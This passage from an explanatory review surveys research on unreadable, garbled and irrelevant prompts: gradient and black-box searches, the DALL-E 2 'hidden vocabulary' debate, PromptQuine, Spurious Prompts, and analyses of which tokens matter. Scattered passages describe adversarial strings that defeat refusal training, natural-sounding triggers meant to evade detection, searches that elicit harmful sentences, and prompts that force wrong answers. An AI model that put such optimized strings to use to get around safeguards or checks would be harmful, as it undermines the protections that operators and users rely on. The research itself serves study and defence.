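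Melamed and colleagues tested transfer on 14 models, including Vicuna, and all except Claude 3 Haiku got the top grade on more than half of the prompts. The version of Vicuna used in the search got it on 71 of the 100 prompts, and Gemini Pro got it on 75. The searches for these twins all started from GPT-4's suggestions, so another model might often have been able to answer from the words that were still readable.

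A test on Pythia, a family of open models that differ only in size, avoided this problem by starting from arbitrary tokens. Strings found on the smallest model had an average divergence (lower is better) of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the largest model tested. Strings found on the largest model averaged 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest. Strings from the largest model therefore transferred better, although the smallest model's own strings still worked best on it.

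Similar strings can also defeat the training that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests.

### Why the results are unreadable

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that these searches produce gibberish because nothing in the objective favors readable text. The objective asks how probable an answer a is after a prompt q, and ignores how probable the prompt itself is. Adding this second part gives

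−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

Suppose a nonsense string gives the answer a probability of 90%, while an ordinary question gives it 50%. A search that scores prompts only by the answer's probability selects the nonsense string. But suppose the model assigns the nonsense string itself a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the question 10⁻¹⁵. A search that minimizes the negative natural log of the probability of prompt and answer together selects the question, which scores about 35 against 92 for the nonsense string.

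The group tested this on 371 pairs of questions and answers, using a small Llama model with extra training on such pairs. The usual search often found strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did but were extremely improbable as text. Even with the second part of the objective added, a gradient-based search that started from random tokens produced prompts much less fluent than real questions. Melamed and colleagues had already tried something similar and found that rewarding fluency produced fewer strange tokens but usually a worse match.

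Nando Tezoh and colleagues got better results by also changing how the search moves. They trained a second model to write text backward, so that it could generate a possible question from an answer. Their program then repeatedly proposed replacing, inserting or deleting tokens, and accepted each change with a probability that depended on how the change affected the objective and how likely the program was to propose it. This method produced the most fluent questions of any tested, though they made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did. The missing term explains why nothing steers a search away from gibberish, but where the search starts and how it moves also affect whether it finds readable text.

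*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks easily detect strings like "zoning tapping fiennes", and presents natural-sounding triggers as a way for attackers to get around those checks.

### Searching without a gradient

A search can also work with only a model's outputs. Maus, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, looked for words that make an image generator draw a chosen target instead of what the rest of the prompt describes. Their program picks a point in the space of embeddings, finds the nearest real tokens, generates a few pictures, and uses an image classifier to check whether they show the target. The result helps the program choose the next point. With four tokens and 768 numbers for each, the program searches 3,072 dimensions, and testing one candidate can take several minutes.

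In an example on the blog DebugML, researchers put "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken" in front of the request "a picture of the ocean" and got pictures of airplanes. They found the string on the open model Stable Diffusion, and it also worked on OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They had excluded words directly related to airplanes, and none of the four words produced airplanes alone. A person could still guess the connection, since Pegasus is a winged horse and many photographs from the Second World War show aircraft.

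### The claimed hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

A year earlier, Daras and Dimakis (2022) had reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that text in DALL-E 2's pictures could be used as unreadable prompts. The model was poor at writing, so pictures that were supposed to contain text often contained gibberish. The request "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" produced a picture with the words "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When the researchers entered these as separate prompts, "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds.

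Daras and Dimakis concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have a hidden vocabulary. Another string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs or pests in about half of the pictures. Combining it with the bird string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and the word "eating" gave some pictures of birds eating bugs. Gibberish from a picture of two whales talking about food produced pictures of seafood. But they reported that many strings gave inconsistent results and that reliable ones were hard to find. They suspected that the working strings were adversarial examples for CLIP, which DALL-E 2 used to represent text, and that the model placed "Apoploe vesrreaitais" close to "bird".

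The claim drew criticism within days. Sankaran (2022), in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests*, quotes Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, who thought many of the results looked like random noise. When he added "3d render" to the bug string, he got sea-related pictures instead of bugs. He also thought the researchers had been lucky with the whales. Daras replied with another example, "tiboer", which came from a picture of two men talking about soccer. About four of ten pictures made with it showed sports. Hilton agreed that the bird string worked every time and that there was "for sure something to this", but he did not accept it as evidence of a language.

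The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* (2022) adds that people chose the published pictures from many outputs, and that DALL-E 2 produces a picture for every prompt because it has no way to flag one as unintelligible. An observer can find a connection after seeing the picture. This is a serious problem for the weaker examples, because Daras and Dimakis did not report how often arbitrary nonsense produces a picture that seems to fit. A fair test would fix the strings and their supposed meanings in advance and count the matches.

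The bird string may work reliably without the model having invented any words. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, points out that CLIP splits Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families, into tokens whose opening pieces also occur in "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Millière suggests that the model may have responded to fragments of real bird names in its training data, and considers the term "hidden vocabulary" potentially misleading.

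## Unreadable and irrelevant prompts that improve ordinary tasks

AutoPrompt's unreadable strings made models better at useful tasks. Researchers have since raised scores on ordinary tests by deleting words from readable prompts until the prompts stop making sense, and by giving models instructions about burning scrolls and fitting tiles, with no mention of the task. The gains can be large, but some may come from how the tests limit and score answers.

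### Prompts whose meaning hardly matters

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models use instructions as people do. Their main task was entailment, in which the model reads two passages and decides whether the second follows from the first. They wrote more than 30 prompts, which differed in the text added to the passages:

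| Kind of prompt | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." |
| Null | None |

Given a few labeled examples, models with between 235 million and 175 billion parameters learned about as fast with irrelevant sentences as with proper instructions. They did far worse with no added text, so the text did matter. The effect of misleading instructions varied from model to model.

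T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, could do the task without examples. It scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a prompt that asked whether the text was grammatically correct. All the passages were grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. On average, though, T0++ did better with proper instructions than with any other kind of prompt.

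Webson and Pavlick found that the answer words mattered more than the instructions. When they trained a small model on 32 examples with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped, its median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points lower than with the normal meanings. Another model often learned faster from a misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper one with "cat" and "dog".

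A later experiment with people makes these results seem less strange. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave similar prompts to online workers, who answered "Yes" or "No". When the added text was a complaint about Middle English grammar, people's answers matched the entailment task's answers 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 83% for T0++. Two related passages and a yes-or-no choice are apparently often enough to suggest the task.

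People and models differed more when the instruction was misleading. The researchers chose passages for which the entailment task and the misleading instruction had opposite answers. When asked whether two passages had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored 0% on entailment, while T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 followed the instructions more often than the other models, but its behavior varied widely from prompt to prompt.

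### Learned vectors, strange strings and formatting

A prompt can consist of trained embeddings instead of words. A training program can add a few extra embeddings and adjust them by gradient descent while holding the model's weights fixed. Webson and Pavlick note that the resulting vectors often don't correspond to any real word.

Researchers can read such a vector by looking up the token with the nearest embedding. But in 2022, Daniel Khashabi and colleagues showed that vectors that work for one task can decode to text about something unrelated, so the decoded text is an unreliable guide to what the vectors do.

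Also in 2022, Mingkai Deng and colleagues introduced RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts. The network proposes a string of tokens, is rewarded based on how well the target model does the task with that string, and adjusts its next proposals. Searches of this kind produce strings such as "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory", which helps a model sort news stories by topic.

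How much such strings help depends on the model. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) tested RLPrompt on six classification tasks against an ordinary prompt with one worked example per class. RLPrompt's strings were a few tokens long and came without worked examples. On GPT-2, RLPrompt averaged 58.7% and the ordinary prompt 41.0%. On the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RLPrompt averaged 67.5% and the ordinary prompt 69.6%.

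Even in a readable prompt, formatting details that should make no difference to the task can affect scores, as Melanie Sclar and colleagues pointed out in 2024. In one example from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), labeling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

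### PromptQuine deletes tokens from worked examples

Wang and colleagues suspected that ordinary prompts contain tokens that make a model do worse. They started with worked examples, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: great", and let a program called PromptQuine delete tokens. The program can't add, replace or reorder anything.

A prompt of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ possible shortened versions, so the program can't try them all. The group first tried ranking tokens by the model's attention to them, or by gradient-based estimates of their influence, and deleting them in that order. Neither ranking reliably predicted which deletions would help.

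PromptQuine instead uses an evolutionary search. The simpler of its two versions works as follows:

1. Fill a population with 30 copies of the original prompt.
2. Draw a fifth of the population at random and choose the prompt with the highest score.
3. Copy that prompt and delete one to four random tokens from the copy.
4. Make 50 such copies, score them, and keep the best 30 as the next population.
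5. Repeat until the search reaches a set number of prompts, often 10,000, or the average prompt has fewer than 15 tokens.

After each round, the search discards all the old prompts, however well they scored. This keeps an early success from taking over the search, since the best final prompt may descend from one that looked mediocre.

For classification, the score depends on how clearly the model prefers the correct label:

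gap = P(correct label) − highest P(any other label)

The program multiplies a positive gap by 200 and a negative one by 180. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the next label 0.3, the prompt's score for that example is 60. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is -54. The score changes with small improvements that would not change the number of correct answers.

A prompt can do well on the few examples used for scoring and badly elsewhere. When the search ends, the program therefore takes the top 5% or 10% of all the prompts it tried, measures their accuracy on 200 labeled examples and selects the best. Wang and colleagues then tested this prompt on separate data. Their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over several sets of worked examples, were:

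| Task | One example per class | After deletion | Four examples per class | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews | 95.9% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 66.7% | 86.5% | 74.0% | 93.1% |
| News topics | 83.7% | 89.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| Five-level business reviews | 52.2% | 59.7% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Entailment | 61.9% | 69.2% | 60.0% | 78.6% |
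| Question topics | 57.1% | 64.2% | 54.4% | 66.2% |
| Average | 69.6% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 81.3% |

The gains differ widely between tasks. With four examples per class, two of the six tasks, subjectivity and entailment, account for about two thirds of the total gain. Accuracy on film reviews was already near 95%, so it had little room to rise.

Shortening a prompt doesn't help by itself. With one example per class, PromptQuine removed about 53% of the tokens. LLMLingua, a program designed to shorten prompts without losing information, removed 30% and lowered the average slightly, to 68.1%. Its successor removed 71% and lowered the average to 55.7%.

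Readable prompts can achieve most of the same improvement. The group also tested Promptbreeder, which uses a language model to rewrite instructions in ordinary English and keeps the best versions. It averaged 75.8%, 1.7 points below PromptQuine with one example per class. Promptbreeder's original code was not available, so the group rebuilt it, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the comparison.

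Deletion also helped a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, raising its average from 72.6% to 81.0%, while Promptbreeder reached 78.7%. A simpler program that tried deleting each token in turn, from left to right, raised the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 68.0% to 77.1%. It barely changed accuracy on questions about everyday physical tasks, which went from 75.4% to 75.1%.

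### The pruned "step by step" sentence

One of the group's examples starts from a well-known instruction for arithmetic problems. The full sentence asks the model to work the problem out "in a step by step way" to be sure of the right answer. With it, text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, scored 81.5%. The group then deleted words in two stages:

| Sentence added to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
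| None | 17.7% |
| Full sentence | 81.5% |
| "Let's work out step by step to be sure we have the right answer." | 85.3% |
| "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer." | 86.7% |

The last version is ungrammatical but still understandable. The version in ordinary English accounted for 3.8 of the 5.2 points of improvement. Both gains are small compared with the effect of adding any of these sentences, so the request to work in steps matters much more than the broken grammar.

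### Small changes of template after pruning

PromptQuine doesn't remove sensitivity to formatting. Wang and colleagues ran it on three templates for the entailment task that differed only in separators, spacing, signal words such as "Answer:", and small details of the instructions. Accuracy after pruning ranged from 60.8% to 75.1%. That 14.3-point difference is about twice the gain from pruning on this task with one example per class. On the questions about physical tasks, accuracy varied less, from 79.5% to 82.1%.

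One reason is that the search can only delete text, so it cannot add a helpful word or separator that a template lacks. The group suggests allowing insertions and replacements, but expects the search to discard many useful additions before they can improve results.

### Searching for instructions that never mention the task

*Spurious Prompts* searched for readable prompts instead. One prompt for school word problems tells the model to act as an archivist who burns a scroll until a single symbol survives. It also tells the model to use few words and begin the last line with "Final answer:".

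The search needs only the target model's answers:

1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 candidate prompts for a task.
2. A filter rejects every candidate that contains a banned word. For mathematics, the list includes "number", "equation", "calculate" and "proof".
3. The target model answers labeled questions with each remaining prompt, and the program keeps the five prompts with the highest accuracy.
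4. Qwen3.5-27B writes 24 variations on these five. The filter and the test then run again, mostly on new questions.
5. After three rounds of variations, the program compares the best candidates on a validation set and selects one.

The team also told Qwen3.5-27B to avoid words such as "correct", "precise" and "verify", which would encourage careful work on any task, and asked it for prompts that felt mysterious, with sealed rooms, rituals or night watches.

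The tests covered school and competition mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. For comparison, the team used seven general-purpose prompts, including the usual request to think step by step. It also used PromptWizard, a program that rewrites prompts for a specific task and may mention that task. The averages over seven tests were:

| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompts |
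|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

Spurious prompts had the highest average only on the largest model. On the smallest, the ordinary step-by-step request was the best general-purpose prompt and scored about a point higher than the spurious prompts. Comparing spurious prompts with PromptWizard is fairer, because the general-purpose prompts were not developed using labeled questions.

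The team also searched for one prompt per model that would work on all seven tests. On Qwen3.5-27B, this prompt averaged 73.3%, about the same as using a separate prompt for each test.

### How irrelevant the prompts are

A prompt can still describe the task by analogy when some words are banned. The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, describes four tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot. A person who read this before a multiple-choice question could easily see the connection.

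The team's analysis of a prompt for the murder mysteries supports this reading. The prompt describes four catalog cards and includes an instruction to file the one that matches. The team explains that the cards stand for the four answer options and the instruction specifies how to select one.

*Spurious Prompts* tests relevance differently, by measuring the similarity between embeddings of each prompt and a description of its task. Spurious prompts were about as far from the task descriptions as random text, such as a request for notes on restoring a lighthouse lens. This supports the claim that the prompts and tasks have different subjects. But the measure may not detect shared structure, which a story about choosing a tile can have with a multiple-choice question on another subject.

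The same problem affects the team's attempts to steer models toward particular answers. To make a model always choose option A, one prompt describes a cave in which only the first breath is visible and tells the model to record that breath and dismiss the rest. This is a metaphor for picking the first answer. With prompts of this kind, Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer.

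Direct orders worked much better when the requested answer was harder to describe by analogy. The team tried to make models answer word problems with particular kinds of numbers, regardless of the correct answer. Qwen3.5-27B responded as follows:

| Requested answer | Direct order | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| An even number | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| A prime number | 65.7% | 15.4% |
| A number below 10 | 78.0% | 18.3% |

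On the three smaller models, spurious prompts usually did slightly better than direct orders, but their success rates for even and prime numbers were close to those in the table. Some of those rates may simply reflect how often the models give even or prime answers without steering, which *Spurious Prompts* doesn't report.

The team also searched for prompts that produce wrong answers. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B was wrong 72.2% of the time with these prompts and 71.1% of the time when told directly to pick the most incorrect answer. Random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so neither method made the model reliably avoid the correct answer.

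### The gibberish test

To test whether the stories mattered, the team replaced most of their text with invented strings such as "q9&1!x" and repeated the search on GPQA. Qwen3.5-27B answered 55.2% correctly with these prompts, compared with 54.4% for readable spurious prompts and 41.1% for the best general-purpose prompt. The team concludes that structural constraints alone can change a model's behavior.

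However, one of these prompts still includes the English phrases "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "Do not write more", and ends by asking for only the option letter. These English instructions might account for the whole improvement. Testing them without the gibberish would show whether they do, but the team did not report such a test.

With gibberish prompts meant to force option A, Qwen3.5-27B chose it 56.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% with the readable metaphors. This gap would be expected if the readable prompts work by conveying "choose the first" in other words, since gibberish can hardly convey a metaphor.

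The test set is also small. GPQA has no separate training set, so the team used 80% of its questions for the search and kept 20% for the test. The general-purpose prompts' scores are multiples of 1/90, which suggests about 90 test questions. If so, the difference between 55.2% and 54.4% is less than one question, and a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The advantage over the best general-purpose prompt, about 12 questions, is harder to attribute to chance, but it could still come from the leftover English.

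### A limit of 256 tokens

On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 18% and 34% with the seven general-purpose prompts. Those scores are low for a model that answered more than 90% of school word problems correctly with a spurious prompt. It scored 33.3% with PromptWizard, 46.0% with the spurious prompts and 50.7% with the universal prompt.

A likely reason is that *Spurious Prompts* limited every answer to 256 tokens, according to its appendix. That is usually less than 200 English words, so a model that works through a competition problem in steps can easily reach the limit before it gives a final answer. The test would then count the problem as wrong, even if the reasoning was going well. A prompt that makes the model brief would improve the score by letting it finish.

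The universal prompt for Qwen3.5-27B fits this explanation. It asks the model to remove context and justification and output only the result, and it contains no story. The lowest MATH500 score, 18%, came from a prompting method that has the model recall similar problems before solving the new one. Recalling them uses up much of the space.

A comparison between models also supports this explanation. With PromptWizard's prompts, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 83.1% on the school word problems, below the 88.8% of the much smaller OLMo-3-7B. With spurious prompts, Qwen led by 92.0% to 89.7%. If Qwen tends to write longer solutions, the limit would have lowered its score more than OLMo's.

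Other results fit less well. The murder mysteries also require several steps of reasoning, but spurious prompts gave Qwen3.5-27B no advantage on them, scoring 69.3% compared with 70.0% for the best general-purpose prompts. On the smallest model, a prompt containing only the instruction about the final line did little better than chance on the mysteries, and accuracy rose when the team added other parts of the story. So output format can't explain everything, although the mysteries' test set appears to have only 50 questions.

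The team does not report how long the answers were or how many reached the limit, so the size of the effect is unknown. Rerunning the tests with a much higher limit would measure it directly. The comparison should also include a plain request to answer briefly, because all the general-purpose prompts ask for reasoning or rereading. If brevity explained most of the gain, spurious prompts would still be useful when answer length is limited, but the gain would not be evidence of a hidden ability in the model.

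### Why the prompts transfer poorly

The team took prompts found for OLMo-3-7B and tested them on other tasks and models. On the school word problems, OLMo scored 89.7% with the prompt found for that task and 84.8% with the one for MATH500, but only 14.2% with the one for medical questions. The two smallest models scored 2.0% and 0.1% with the medical prompt.

*Spurious Prompts* attributes the poor transfer to interactions specific to each model and task. The lowest scores may have a simpler explanation, which is the required answer format. The published prompts for multiple-choice tests tell the model to end with a letter, but word problems need a number. A model that followed such a prompt would get almost every word problem wrong.

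When a prompt is transferred between models, the task stays the same, so a change of task can't explain a drop in accuracy. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8% on the word problems with the prompt found on OLMo, compared with 53.2% with the prompt found on Qwen itself. On Llama-3.2-1B the loss was only about two points. Some prompts therefore seem to depend on a particular model, but to very different degrees.

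### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

Hua and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity is measurement error. Many tests score a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the option labels or by checking for an answer in one exact form. If a new prompt leads the model to write "the second option" where the scoring program accepts only "B", the score falls even though the answer is right.

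The group tested seven models on six sets of questions. They had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts into 12 versions for each set, keeping the task the same. They scored the answers by the usual rules where these existed, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

The scoring method made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the 12 prompts under the usual rules, but only 0.5 points with the judge. With the judge, the average correlation between different prompts' rankings of the four open models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

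On mathematics problems, where the usual scoring program could recognize when two expressions were equal, the rankings were about as stable with the program as with the judge. This makes it less likely that the judge was merely missing real differences. People also checked 600 answers from each set of questions, and their verdicts closely matched the judge's.

These checks also show that a prompt's wording still affects the answers to individual questions. People checked 50 GPQA questions under 12 prompts, and for 48% of them, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy can stay the same despite such changes if a rewording corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong. The changes matter to someone who needs the answer to a particular question, though they can be ignored when comparing models.

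The objection applies only partly to the searches for strange prompts. Hua and colleagues tested ordinary rewordings, so their results do not show how a model responds to gibberish or stories about tiles. But PromptQuine's classification search relies on the probabilities of label words, one of the methods they criticize. Some deletions might help more by making the model likelier to use the expected labels than by improving its judgment of the text. This can't explain the gains on word problems, where the model writes out a solution, although a program still has to find the answer in it.

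A judge would not solve the problem with the 256-token limit either, because even a judge that recognizes a correct answer in unexpected words can't credit an answer that the model never reached.

### Writing prompts for 2026 models

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, so the size of the effect on those models is unknown. The newest models in the study by Hua and colleagues date from early 2025, and the largest in *Spurious Prompts* has 27 billion parameters. Strange prompts added almost nothing on tests where models already scored around 95%, so they may help little on tasks that a current model does well.

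It makes sense to check for ordinary problems before searching for an unreadable prompt. The model may be reaching its output limit, or a program may be rejecting correct answers because of their format. Raising the limit or clearly requesting a particular format may fix the problem. When the answer has to meet a specific requirement, stating that requirement directly is safer, as the results for even and prime numbers on Qwen3.5-27B suggest.

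An automated search makes more sense for a fixed task that a model will repeat many times. It needs labeled examples, and the user must hold some back for a final test. On one graphics processor, PromptQuine took 18 minutes to find a prompt for the subjectivity task and 51 minutes for news topics, but long prompts can take days. Since the results often depend on the model, the user would have to repeat the test, and perhaps the search, every time the model changes.

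Readable prompts are easier to maintain. An engineer can see why a sentence is there and correct it when the task changes, but has no obvious way to edit a string of leftover fragments. If an unreadable prompt scores only a point or two higher than the best readable one, many users would reasonably keep the readable one.

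## What a language model picks out of an unreadable prompt

There are two main explanations for why unreadable prompts work. One is that the model learned a private code in training, in which strings that mean nothing to people have definite meanings. If so, a string's effect should have little to do with what its words normally mean. The other is that the model picks out ordinary words and fragments from the clutter and responds to those. In that case, a few recognizable tokens should account for most of the effect, and changing one of them should change the output in a way that people can understand.

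### Deleting tokens one at a time

Rakotonirina and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B passages from Wikipedia, let it continue each one, and searched for ten tokens that produced exactly the same continuation. They kept only the successes, which left 208 unreadable prompts, each paired with an ordinary one. They then deleted tokens from each prompt, one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same.

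In 73.2% of the prompts, at least one token could be deleted without effect. These prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average, so roughly a fifth of all the tokens did nothing. The search has to fill ten places even when fewer tokens would be enough. Digits, punctuation, pieces of code and other symbols made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the remaining ones, so some of the strangeness is padding. In five other models, the share of prompts with a useless token ranged from 27% to 86%.

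The group could almost never delete the last token. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first is about as common as pairs in ordinary writing. For instance, the string that produces "The film is a mess" ends with an opening quotation mark, as does the ordinary prompt it was paired with, which introduces a quotation from a reviewer. Without its useless tokens, the string is "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and the quotation mark.

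Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, give a similar example from a small model trained on children's stories. They removed each token in turn from "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." and from its garbled counterpart, which ends in "glanced dancers." Removing the final period changed the output the most for both prompts.

### Key tokens and fillers

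Rakotonirina's group next tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training text. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 303, but the median was 15, so a minority of tokens had a great many.

The group calls a token a filler if many other tokens can replace it. These substitutes are often unrelated in meaning, but the prompt fails if the filler is removed without a replacement. Key tokens have few substitutes, and these are usually related in meaning. "Irish" could replace "Ireland" in one prompt, and "Iran" could replace "Tehran" in another.

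The string "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively" makes Pythia continue with ", as if they were a single bird."

- Replacing "Several" with the unrelated word "Accordingly" has no effect, so "Several" acts like a filler.
- Replacing "feather" with "bands" changes "bird" to "band" and leaves the rest alone. "Feather" therefore supplies the subject, and it does so through its ordinary meaning.
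- "Collectively" comes last and leads naturally into "as if they were a single".

In another prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the model's output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The model was therefore probably using the ordinary meaning of the city names rather than reading the prompt as a private code.

However, only about 3% of the replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, which is only modestly above the half expected by chance.

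The order of the tokens also matters, so the prompts are more than lists of keywords. When the group shuffled everything except the last token, the similarity between the new continuation and the original one averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. One likely reason is that many tokens are parts of words, which shuffling separates.

The results for ordinary prompts were much the same. The group could shorten more than 99% of them without changing the continuation, removing 61% of their tokens on average. Again, the last token mattered most, and the rest included fillers and key tokens. Shuffling all but the last token of the shortened prompts gave a similarity of 0.03. Much of the behavior that looks peculiar with unreadable prompts therefore reflects how Pythia handles any text.

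### What the raters could recognize

The group also tested whether people can tell which tokens matter by having raters mark tokens as important or unimportant for the continuation. The tokens marked important had a median of 2 substitutes. For those marked unimportant, the paper gives a median of 15 in its text and 35 in its detailed table, but either figure indicates that the raters could often recognize the key tokens. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four raters agreed 63.3% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from coin tosses.

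The raters were the paper's four authors, and they saw the continuation along with the prompt. Someone who knows that the output mentions a bird will easily pick out "feather". The result therefore shows that people can connect a prompt with its output afterward, but not that they could have predicted the output or that people who didn't know the hypothesis would have chosen the same tokens.

### Strings that models can translate back

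Rakotonirina's prompts only had to produce a particular continuation. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for garbled strings that preserve the content of a text. They shuffled the words of the original, inserted exclamation marks, and then swapped tokens to maximize

Σ log P(S | x, t)

S is the original text, x is the garbled string, and t is a request, such as one to translate the string into natural language. The sum covers several such requests and two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. A string therefore scores well if both models are likely to turn it back into the original text.

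The group then gave garbled texts to other models and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of 100 texts described invented companies and people, so that the models could not answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. These are the average scores of five models that the search had not used, including GPT-4o:

| Version of the text | Invented facts | Easy arithmetic |
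|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

The search starts from the shuffled version, so the token swaps made the texts much easier for these models to use but harder for people to read. The strings also work on models with different designs and training, which makes it unlikely that they exploit a quirk of Mistral or Vicuna.

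But the strings contain some ordinary language. The group garbled the sentence "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", and the result still contains "EcoGardens", "launched", "initiative" and, split in two, "sustainable". It has the French "nouvelles" for "new" and "packstoff", a German word for packing material, for "packaging". A person who knows some French and German could recover most of the sentence. The question "What recent initiative did EcoGardens launch?" can also help, because it leaves only the kind of initiative to find.

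Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep tokens from the original text. When they banned these tokens and started the search without them, the results were significantly worse. This is strong evidence against a private code, which should work without the original words. Duan and colleagues suggest that a better search might reduce the dependence on these tokens. The instructions for writing gibberish prompts in *Spurious Prompts* similarly warn against leaving out all English, because the model would then fail the task.

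To find out what the models use, Duan and colleagues removed each token from the garbled arithmetic problems and measured how much this changed the activations in the last layer of a Llama model. Tokens that also occurred in the original problem generally had the largest effect. The model's representation of a garbled text became more like that of the plain text as the model processed the question. The question apparently helps the model relate the scattered words to one another.

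Four models did much worse on plain problems cut down to their most important words than on the garbled strings. They scored between 12% and 25% with the top 70% of the tokens, and between 41% and 75% with the garbled versions. The shortened problems can lack necessary numbers, so this gap may not mean that the garbled strings carry information beyond the original words. One problem begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The shortened version leaves out the 14, so no one could solve it, while the garbled version keeps all three numbers.

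### Training on garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also trained three models on their strings. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and then garbled them, leaving the answers in plain English. A GPT-4o judge compared the resulting models with models trained on the readable instructions. It preferred the answers of the models trained on garbled instructions 49.8% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would be a tie.

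This sounds like proof that the models understood the instructions, but the answers do much of the teaching. On MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, the group also tested models trained with random tokens or nothing in place of the instructions:

| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Garbled | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
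| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Gemma scored only 2.3 points less with no instructions. The largest model provides better evidence because it scored nearly 12 points more with garbled instructions than with none.

Training models on garbled text also improves their performance on it. Four models trained on 1,333 garbled arithmetic problems, most of them paired with several correct solutions, averaged 31.8% on 654 new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on readable ones. The models must have learned something about this kind of text that carries over to new examples, which could equally be a set of new meanings or a better way of ignoring clutter.

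### Which sentences are easy to produce

If models had a flexible private code, a search should find a prompt for almost any output. Cherepanova and Zou tested this on 800 target sentences from four sources. They searched for 20-token prompts and counted a success only if the model reproduced the target exactly.

| Source of the target | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences | 81% | 55% |
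| Wikipedia | 66% | 40% |
| News headlines | 40% | 29% |
| Company emails | 35% | 20% |

Short targets were much easier than long ones. For sentences of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna and 71% on Llama. Above 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20% of the time on Vicuna and less than 10% on Llama. Success rates also tended to be higher for sources whose sentences were more predictable to the models, though Cherepanova and Zou saw no clear relation for individual sentences. This difference in predictability may be why harmful sentences were the easiest, even though the models had been trained not to write them.

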